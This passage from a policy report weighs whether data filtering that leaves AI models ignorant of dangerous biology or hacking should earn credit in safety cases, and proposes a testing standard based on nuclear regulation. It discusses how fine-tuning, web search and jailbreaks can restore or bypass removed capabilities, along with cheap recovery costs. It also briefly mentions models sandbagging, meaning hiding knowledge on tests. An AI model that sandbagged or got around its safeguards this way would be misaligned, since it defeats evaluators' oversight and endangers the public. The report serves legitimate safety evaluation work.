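Web search makes a filtered model hard to grade because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Under the IAEA's rule for mixed systems, a system can be in the higher categories only if all the components it needs for safety are passive. Once the model can search, its ignorance protects people only if the search tool also withholds dangerous documents. The safety claim then depends on outside software, so the grade drops to "blocked". Adding a classifier to a filtered model that cannot search does not lower its grade, because the claim that the model is ignorant does not depend on the classifier.

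A narrow biological model can be harder to grade. Suppose a protein model is built to predict which mutations would help a virus escape antibodies. Vaccine designers want these predictions, and an attacker might too. Restricting the format does not help, because both could type the same request. Filtering out viral proteins would defeat the model's purpose. The company can only control who uses the model, so its grade for this hazard is "blocked", even though it may be almost as specialised as the chess network.

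### Why a higher grade can be less reliable

The five grades here are ordered only by what the protection depends on, unlike NIOSH's hierarchy of controls, which is ordered by general effectiveness. The IAEA's warning that passive systems are not necessarily reliable applies to these grades too.

Suppose a careless filter leaves a model able to help with 5% of dangerous requests, while a classifier in front of an unfiltered model misses 0.1%. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests:

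- The filtered model helps with 500.
- The model behind the classifier helps with 10.

If both sets of weights leaked, the second model could help with all 10,000, while the first would still help with only 500 until someone fine-tuned it. So the better choice depends on how likely a leak is and how good the filter and classifier are.

Methods with lower grades also sometimes do better in real tests. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt, circuit breaking kept scores on the biology test lower than filtering did. Filtering did better on average against a different kind of prompt attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human testing for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions.

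A classifier can be fail-safe against some failures but not others. The IAEA calls a component fail-safe if a given failure leads directly to a safe condition, and stresses that the term applies only to a stated kind of failure. A developer can make a classifier fail-safe against crashing by withholding every answer until the classifier works again. The classifier is still not fail-safe against mistaking a dangerous request for a harmless one, because the answer then reaches the user.

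### What the grades are useful for

Grades help a reviewer predict which protections will last when circumstances change. The IAEA uses the term "grace period" for how long a plant stays safe after an accident without anyone taking action. A reviewer could similarly ask how long an AI safeguard would last if its developer stopped maintaining it. A classifier might last until attackers found a new way around it, and suppression of a capability might last until someone fine-tuned the model. A model trained on filtered data would lack the removed knowledge until someone trained it on the subject or gave it the right documents.

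The grades can also reveal safeguards that would fail together. A classifier, a switched-off module and identity checks all depend on the weights staying on the company's servers, so one theft would defeat all three, though the company might count them as separate layers of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that layering flawed techniques can offer much stronger protection, but this works best when the layers have different weaknesses. If the company had also filtered the training data, the thief would still have to restore the missing knowledge.

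Finally, a grade can rule out some safety arguments before any testing. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives the example of a safety case showing that a system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. A model in the "blocked" grade cannot meet that standard, because nobody on those servers has to run the classifier. A model in another grade might, depending on how much work it would take to restore the capability, which the grade does not measure.

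## Should designed inability earn credit in an AI safety case?

A developer who filters virology out of a model's training data currently gets much the same treatment as one whose model failed a virology test. Leading AI companies and the EU relax some requirements for less dangerous models, but they judge the danger mainly by testing the finished model and give little weight to how the developer built it.

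A reviewer could reward the design by accepting a safety analysis that assumes the model lacks the ability, asking for fewer or cheaper tests, allowing lighter safeguards once the model is in use, or letting the developer publish the weights. The evidence supports some of these rewards much better than others.

### What current rules reward

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and it then needs safeguards before release. OpenAI lists training-data filtering as a possible safeguard, alongside unlearning and refusal training. All three support the claim that malicious users cannot get the capability out of the model.

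A filter therefore counts as one of several safeguards only if it works partly and the model still reaches the threshold. If it works well, the model never reaches the threshold and OpenAI has no safeguards to assess. OpenAI also accepts the claim that a model cannot cause severe harm on its own because it cannot act autonomously. It marks safeguards for that claim as "not applicable" because the claim rests on evaluation alone.

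In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first assesses "inherent risk", which here means risk before any mitigation. Google deems a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels. The framework's examples of safeguards against misuse include safety training after pre-training, monitoring and user verification, but not data filtering. Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot do severe harm by scheming also relies on test results.

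In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to use classifiers, access controls, red-teaming and security measures against chemical and biological weapons risks. It gives inability a larger role in arguments about sabotage by a misaligned AI system. While that risk is merely plausible, a developer's safety case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies to the case.

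The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its list of example safeguards starts with filtering training data. However, the example it gives of data to filter is not dangerous knowledge but data that might teach a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer.

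The EU code also contains the clearest existing form of credit. For a given risk, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, usually one that has been through a full risk assessment, if these conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
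- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

The developer of a qualifying model does not have to get independent evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. A filter can help a model qualify by lowering its scores, but a model that scored equally badly for any other reason would also qualify. The design matters mainly as a possible reason for a model not to qualify, such as when the developer of a new model dropped a filter that the reference model had.

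Two companies give some weight to a model's history. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model made by fine-tuning or compressing one it found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Google considers a model's provenance, size and benchmark scores when deciding whether a new version needs a full reassessment. Both companies mostly look at descent from a tested model, but they already accept evidence other than test results.

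### Would credit encourage developers to filter?

There is little published debate about credit for designed inability. Arguments in the rest of this section are original to this report unless attributed to a source.

One reason to give credit is that developers may otherwise have little reason to pay for filtering. Suppose a company spends $300 million on training a model and $1 billion a year on running it. A filter adds 1% to the training cost, and a classifier that screens every request adds 5% to the running cost:

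- The filter costs $3 million once.
- The classifier costs $50 million a year.

If the filter lets the company drop the classifier, the company saves $47 million in the first year. If the company must keep the classifier, the filter is an extra expense and may also make the model less useful.

Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to include decisions made during development, so they would presumably welcome some recognition for filtering. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports a more general version of the idea, calling on regulators and developers to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

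Two points weaken the incentive argument. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers already use basic data filtering. A filter that works also lowers a model's test scores, which already helps the model stay below existing thresholds. Extra credit would matter mainly where tests cannot distinguish a thorough filter from a superficial one.

A model can do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and still have some of that knowledge. Suppose a dangerous subject has ten topics and the standard test covers eight. If a developer filtered out only those eight, the model could score no better than guessing, just as it would if all ten had been removed. A record of what the filter covered would show the difference, so a reviewer has a reason to examine the design even without intending to relax any requirements because of it.

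### What design history adds to a failed test

The main objection to crediting the design is that tests make the design irrelevant. A model that cannot help with a weapon is equally safe whether or not the developer planned it that way. Nobody quoted here puts the objection in these words, but OpenAI's and Google's thresholds apply to what a model can do, regardless of what the developer intended.

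The objection would be right if tests never missed an ability. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. Because tests can miss abilities, what the reviewer knew beforehand affects how much a model's failure to show one proves.

Suppose a reviewer thinks an ordinary model of a certain size has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that a good filter lowers this to 10%. The test misses the ability in 20% of the models that have it.

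| | Has the ability, but the test misses it | Lacks the ability | Chance of having the ability after failing the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered model | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 17% |
| Filtered model | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 ÷ 0.92 = 2% |

Neither model showed the dangerous capability on the test, but the reviewer has much better grounds for trusting that result for the filtered model. If the test missed the capability only 1% of the time, the chance that the model has it anyway would fall to about 1% for the unfiltered model and 0.1% for the filtered one, so the design matters less as tests improve. If either model does show the capability, its design earns no credit.

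Design history also helps explain a low score. A model may score low because it is concealing knowledge, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and studies as a risk in its own right. That explanation is less likely if the developer kept the knowledge out of training.

This reasoning holds only if the reviewer has evidence for the 10% figure and the filter and the test do not share blind spots. In the ten-topic example, both overlook the same two topics, so the test result gives no evidence about them. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that rely on one temperature sensor have the same problem.

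The way a company reports its results can also hide whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compared what several older models knew about dangerous chemistry with how often they complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with 10% to 15% of requests, but o1's accuracy on the chemistry was 70% to 75% and Gemini's was about 45%. Someone who saw only the compliance rates would have rated the two models about equally safe, although a jailbreak could have exposed more dangerous knowledge in o1.

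The paper proposes that companies publish results from before and after mitigation, which would show this difference for refusal training. The proposal works less well for filtering. If a company counts the filter as a mitigation, the "before" model is an unfiltered one that it may never have trained. If the company counts the filter as part of the original model, both scores are low, and the company would also have to describe the filter to explain why.

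Researchers disagree about how long a filter's effect lasts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested image-generating models. Even after the researchers removed every training image that any automated judge flagged, the models still produced some unsafe images. Fine-tuning them on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe images in every version. The paper concludes that developers should treat safety from filtering as a starting point that later training can weaken.

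In biology, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering survived fine-tuning on unrelated text. This difference fits their suspicion that facts are easier to filter out than behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to how a model was built when it lacks knowledge than when it lacks a behaviour.

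The theory is incomplete even for knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. It also cites a 2025 finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model.

The most defensible position is that a model's design history can support a test but cannot replace it. Feakins and colleagues come closest to this view. Under it, a safety analysis could assume that a model lacks an ability only when both the tests and the design support that conclusion, and only for a named hazard and setting. The EU code already calls for developers to describe foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold. For a filtered model, those would include further training and access to a search engine.

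### Fewer or cheaper tests

Designed inability is a poor reason to test a new model less. A training-data filter can fail, so the developer has more to check, including what the filter missed and how easily someone could restore the removed knowledge. A developer who trusts that a model is "filtered" may not look for these problems, much as the IAEA feared that people would assume passive equipment was reliable.

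The argument for fewer tests is stronger for minor changes to a model that has already passed a full evaluation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is a long time to spend on every small update. A developer could run quick automated tests on minor versions, then repeat the full evaluation when the model gets larger, gains tools or is trained on new data. Westinghouse similarly reused AP600 results for the AP1000.

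Developers should still pay for outside evaluation of models built without dangerous capabilities, even though the EU code waives it for "similarly safe" models. A filter's designers are the people least likely to notice a topic they forgot. Evaluators who write their own questions without seeing the list of filtered terms are more likely to find it.

The code makes its relief reversible. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This may be reasonable for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but it would do little good for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

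### Lighter safeguards after release

A company that hosts its own model could gain the most from looser requirements for other safeguards. Classifiers cost money to run and update, and they sometimes block biologists doing legitimate work. If the model never learned virology, the classifiers have much less to block, and a server fault cannot give the model the missing knowledge.

Search weakens this argument because the model could look up what it never learned, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. A company could therefore use lighter safeguards for a version without search, but it would need to add full screening before connecting it to the internet.

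Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, whereas Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its classifiers. Jerry Wei objected to broad filtering partly because honest scientists would lose that knowledge too. The problem may be worse in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Rules that favoured filtering over classifiers could leave defenders with weaker tools while attackers used another company's model.

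The EU code favours targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort. A company could offer vetted laboratories a removable virology module or a private database. But it would then have to protect the complete system, which should not get the relief meant for the filtered one.

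A company could also keep the classifier but use a cheaper one. Suppose a filtered model can help with 5% of dangerous requests, and a cheap classifier misses 2%. If the two protections fail independently, the share of requests that get real help is:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

This combination is as good as an unfiltered model behind a classifier that misses 0.1% of dangerous requests. The NRC made a comparable decision about the AP600's backup equipment, which had to meet a lower standard but still had to work. The calculation is wrong if the two protections miss the same requests. For instance, questions that look like ordinary biology might get past the classifier and also concern material that the filter left in the training data.

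### Permission to publish the weights

Designed inability is most valuable when a developer publishes a model's weights, because every copy has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering training data as a promising way to make open-weight models more resistant to tampering. But mistakes are also hardest to correct once the weights are published.

The strongest argument against allowing credit for designed inability is that recovering the missing capability can cost very little. In the protein-model experiments, the most expensive recovery took at most $79 of computing. The EU code's rules on protecting weights from theft describe a serious non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A group with that budget could pay for the recovery more than 10,000 times. Recovery in a language model might also require tens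 of thousands of dollars' worth of data, which the group could also afford.

Supporters of filtering can reply that if a developer is going to publish a model anyway, a filtered one should usually take more work to misuse than one that has only learned to refuse. This is a good reason to expect open-weight developers to filter, but it does not show that a filtered model is safe enough to publish.

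The companies' frameworks do not make publication depend on filtering. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a significant change that may need a new assessment, and calls for testers to fine-tune the model before release. Google can publish even a model that reaches a critical capability level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Both companies also consider what other models already make possible. If attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model, publishing a filtered one adds little danger, but the filter also protects hardly anyone. Google acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and filtering open-weight models is probably one of them. A regulator that rewarded a single company for filtering might gain little safety.

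Permission to publish a model's weights should therefore depend on whether skilled testers can restore the ability with a realistic budget. The filter does not justify publication if they succeed, but if they fail, the design gives some reason to expect the result to last, because a cleverer prompt cannot by itself supply facts that the model never learned and cannot infer. Lasting protection matters for published weights because people can keep attacking them for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer ran the tests.

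## What would a demonstration standard for designed inability require?

When skilled testers fail to restore a missing capability, the developer may really have removed it, or the testers may have stopped too early or tried the wrong attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody has established standard procedures for such tests. The US rule for passive reactors, 10 CFR 50.43(e), is a useful starting point because it sets out what an applicant must demonstrate without dictating the design.

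The standard below adapts that rule to AI. It is a proposal, and no regulator or company has adopted it.

| Nuclear rule | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate each safety feature | Name the hazard, audit the filter, and compare the model with an unfiltered but otherwise identical one |
| Show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable | Test the model with tools, documents, other models and further training |
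| Supply enough data to check the computer codes | Show that results from small models predict results from large ones |
| Or test a prototype plant | Or attack the finished, full-size model before release |

### Showing that the filter caused the ignorance

The developer starts by naming a hazard and a setting. The hazard might be expert help with a dangerous virus, and the setting might be someone with basic training using a downloaded model without access to a search engine.

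Auditors then check the filter. Reading a random sample of the documents it kept is a weak test. If one in 100,000 of those documents covers the subject, auditors who read 3,000 have a 97% chance of finding none, even though a collection of 100 million would contain 1,000.

Planting documents works better. The auditors mix 1,000 documents on the subject into the collection and count how many get past the filter. If 20 do, the filter misses about 2%. The planted documents should be real, because Chen and colleagues misjudged how well their filters would work when they relied on synthetic ones. The auditors remove the planted documents before training.

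They also need to know that the developer trained the model on the filtered collection and not another. Researchers are working on cryptographic records that would let a developer prove this without publishing the data.

The comparison model is just as important. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training its open-weight model gpt-oss. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and finds no clear difference in biology. But some other difference between the two models could have hidden the effect of cutting the data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their filtered and unfiltered models the same design and the same amount of training.

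Testing an unfiltered model also shows whether the test can detect the effect of filtering. If the unfiltered model fails, the filtered model's failure isn't evidence that filtering worked. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too badly on medical exams, even without filtering, to show whether filtering had made any difference.

### Testing the model with everything around it

A test of the model alone can miss most of the danger. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, they found that most of the improvement came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web.

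The proposed standard would therefore cover four additions: tools, documents, other models and further training. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, as with the four operating conditions at Chernobyl. Testers should begin with all four present, since an attacker can deliberately supply them all. If the attack succeeds, they can remove one addition at a time to see which ones mattered.

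Other models need particular attention because an attacker could get facts from a weak open model that knows virology and give them to a stronger filtered model that can plan and run a project. Each model might pass its own safety test.

Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model that knows a subject may also search better than one that doesn't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. To measure how much a filter still limits a model that can search, testers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same search engine and the same long tasks. If both did equally well, the filter should not count as a safeguard in that setting.

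### Predicting large models from small ones

Few developers can afford to train a leading model twice, so most of the matched pairs will be small. Rathi and Radford's largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, and filtering became more effective with size throughout that range. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 500 times the size of their largest. By comparison, the AP1000 reactor had only 1.76 times the power of the AP600, but the NRC still sponsored new tests of the process that differed most.

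*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models trained without a filter for low-quality text did worse when trained with little compute, but that large models with enough training caught up. The paper does not cover filters for dangerous text, and the published results on those suggest the opposite trend so far. It still gives a reason for caution, because an effect that is clear in small models can disappear in large ones.

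A developer could test its predictions by training pairs of models at several sizes, writing down the result it expects at the next size, and then training that pair to check. If it correctly predicted the result at 10 billion parameters from pairs with 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion, it would have grounds for a claim about 30 billion, but not about a trillion.

The prototype route avoids this extrapolation. The AI equivalent of a prototype plant is the finished model on isolated, heavily guarded servers.

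An AI prototype has two advantages over a reactor. Its weights will be exactly the same as the released model's, and testers can push it into its most dangerous state, then start again with a fresh copy. The developer would still need the filter audit and at least one small matched pair, because the tests alone would show only an observed inability rather than a designed one.

### Choosing the opponent before the test

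A finding that testers could not restore the capability means little unless we know what kind of attacker they were imitating. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer could run the tests first and then define the attacker to match the testers who failed.

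Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. They point out that the groups help one another. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A model with public weights therefore has to withstand attacks from the strongest group likely to share its work.

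The testers also need to define success. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, the attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and remains generally capable. A model that has regained some knowledge of virology but can no longer write a coherent paragraph doesn't count as a success. Because defences erode, testers should keep training the model until they succeed or use up the stated budget, and report how much ability they had restored at each stage of the budget.

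The recovery cost then has to be compared with the cheapest other way to get the same help, such as downloading a different model, tricking a hosted one or hiring an expert:

| Cost of restoring the filtered model | Cheapest alternative | What the release saves an attacker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | Nothing |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |

In cybersecurity, the alternative may already be easy to obtain. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete software exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

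A standard based only on comparison with alternatives would weaken over time. If every developer could publish a model that scored three points higher than the best one available, ten successive releases could raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The standard therefore also needs a fixed limit on the help a model may give, whatever else is available.

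### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the opponent would be skilled, able to collect specialist data and spend at least $1 million on computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and for hacking.

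The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost no general ability. In biology, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The modified model was also still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model.

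Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking. The model solved none of the simulated networks unless it had hints.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold in either area. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

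Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. But they did not train gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. They were testing whether the model was safe enough to publish, not how well the filtering would withstand attack. A claim of designed inability would require testing the model after training it on those documents.

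Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November, Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, had called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases.

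### What 300 failed attacks prove

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted by Zhang). But testers can use failed attacks to estimate an upper limit on how often a particular kind of attack succeeds.

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is:

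0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If 300 attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures, and lowering it to one in 10 million takes about 30 million.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried ten methods 30 times each, and each method either always works or never does, then the 300 failures show only that ten methods failed. With ten trials, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

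The limit also doesn't apply to opponents stronger than the testers. If a filtered model would recover its virology knowledge after 500 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the testers stop at 300 million, all 300 attempts will fail, and so would another 3,000. An opponent who fine-tunes it on 500 million tokens will succeed. Likewise, the limit doesn't apply to the model with a search engine if all 300 attempts were made without one.

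Even a correct 1% limit may be too high for a model that many people attack, so the description of the opponent should include how many attempts they can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group privately searching public code for flaws. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

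### Why outsiders should repeat the tests

Developers of defences tend to report better results than other researchers who attack those defences. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers that introduce a post-training defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

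The NRC sponsored its own tests of the AP600, and an AI reviewer should likewise sponsor its own tests of a model. The outside testers would need the weights, the filter's records and the unfiltered comparison model. They should choose their attacks and write their questions after the developer has finished the filter, so that nobody can tune the filter to the tests.

For an open-weight model, the demonstration has to happen before release. Anthropic and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, both published assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026, after the model had been released.

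In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on secure working conditions, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This arrangement could be adapted to let assessors examine a dangerous comparison model without taking a copy away.

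### When credit should end

Four changes should end credit until the developer has new evidence:

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New tools | The model may be able to look up what it never learned |
| Further training | The new data may contain the missing knowledge |
| Cheaper computing | The same budget buys a longer attack |
| A more capable successor | It may infer more from the same filtered data |

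Tse and colleagues propose a similar list of reasons to repeat tests, which also includes changes to a model's architecture and to how the developer releases it.

Credit should expire even if the developer changes nothing. According to eCFR, Part 53 requires a nuclear operator to keep its risk analysis up to date with changes to the plant and maintain it at least every five years. Five years is far too long for AI. If restoring a capability costs $80,000 and the price of computing halves every two years, the cost falls below $50,000 in about 16 months.

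Advances in other AI models can also make an attack easier. O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, but capable models can now write some of that data. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to produce part of their training data.

A developer cannot withdraw published weights, so the safety margin at release has to be large enough to last for as long as people use the model. If people are likely to use it for four years and the price of computing halves every two years, the recovery cost should start at four times the minimum.

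Monitoring can show when that margin is running out. The developer can run the original hazard test on modified versions that people post publicly. Statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently can help identify those versions. This monitoring can't show what someone does with a private copy. If a public version has regained the capability, the developer can warn others and stop claiming credit for later models that use the same filter.

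### The cost and danger of comparison models

Filtering costs much less than training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

The comparison models cost more. If a company spends $300 million training its main model, a full-size unfiltered copy would cost about another $300 million. The company could instead train three small pairs, each with one filtered and one unfiltered model, using 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the main model's compute per model. All six would cost 2.8% as much as the main model, or $8.4 million. That is a substantial expense, but it might be worthwhile for a company that wants permission to drop a classifier that costs $50 million a year.

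A more serious objection is that the standard requires developers to create the kind of model they are trying to avoid. An unfiltered model of the largest size could be dangerous if someone stole it, and so could a filtered model after a successful attack.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to pairs of small models, which are usually too weak to give an attacker much help. Researchers can also test filtering on a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, though success there doesn't prove that the method works for virology. With knowledge localisation, the complete model can serve as a rough comparison for the version with the module deleted. Some companies may already have an unfiltered model for use on their own servers.

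For a full-size model, the developer should use the prototype route instead of training an unfiltered copy. Testers would train a secured copy of the finished model on the documents that the filter removed, measure how much training it takes to restore the missing capability, and then delete the result. This temporarily creates a dangerous model. OpenAI accepted a similar risk with gpt-oss and did not release the modified weights. A developer that cannot secure such a copy should not get credit for the filter.

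### A worked case

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model has 6.9 billion parameters and public weights, and comes with an unfiltered twin. The named hazard is that the model supplies the biology covered by the public test they used. Under the proposed standard, a reviewer might decide as follows:

| Claim | Credit? | Evidence that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model, without documents, lacks the tested biology | Yes | Outside testers bring it out with better prompts |
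| Fine-tuning on unrelated text does not restore it | Yes, for the kinds of text tested | Another ordinary dataset restores it |
| The model lacks real weapons knowledge | No, because the tests used harmless substitutes | Secure tests by specialists |
| The model cannot help someone who supplies documents | No, because it used them well | A new safeguard that survives fine-tuning |
| The model cannot help with long projects | No, because the tests used only single questions | Long tasks, with the unfiltered twin for comparison |
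| A much larger model with the same filter would also lack the biology | No, because the language models were all one size | Matched pairs at several sizes |
| A skilled, well-funded opponent cannot restore the biology | No | None for a model this small |

The two claims that earn credit would let a safety analysis assume, in a narrow setting, that the model lacks the filtered knowledge, but they would not justify publishing the weights. The team also published the model's unfiltered counterpart, which was reasonable because the models were weak and the test material was harmless. But an attacker who wants the missing biology can download that counterpart for free, so the filter provides no practical protection.

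The last row is "none" because restoring a capability never has to cost more than retraining the model. The longest attack used 305 million tokens and cost about $50 in computing. At that rate, repeating all 550 billion tokens of the original training would cost about $90,000, and the training data is public. An opponent with €1 million could afford to retrain the whole model several times. A filter can get credit against such an opponent only if the model would cost far more than €1 million to train and tests show that restoring the capability costs nearly as much.
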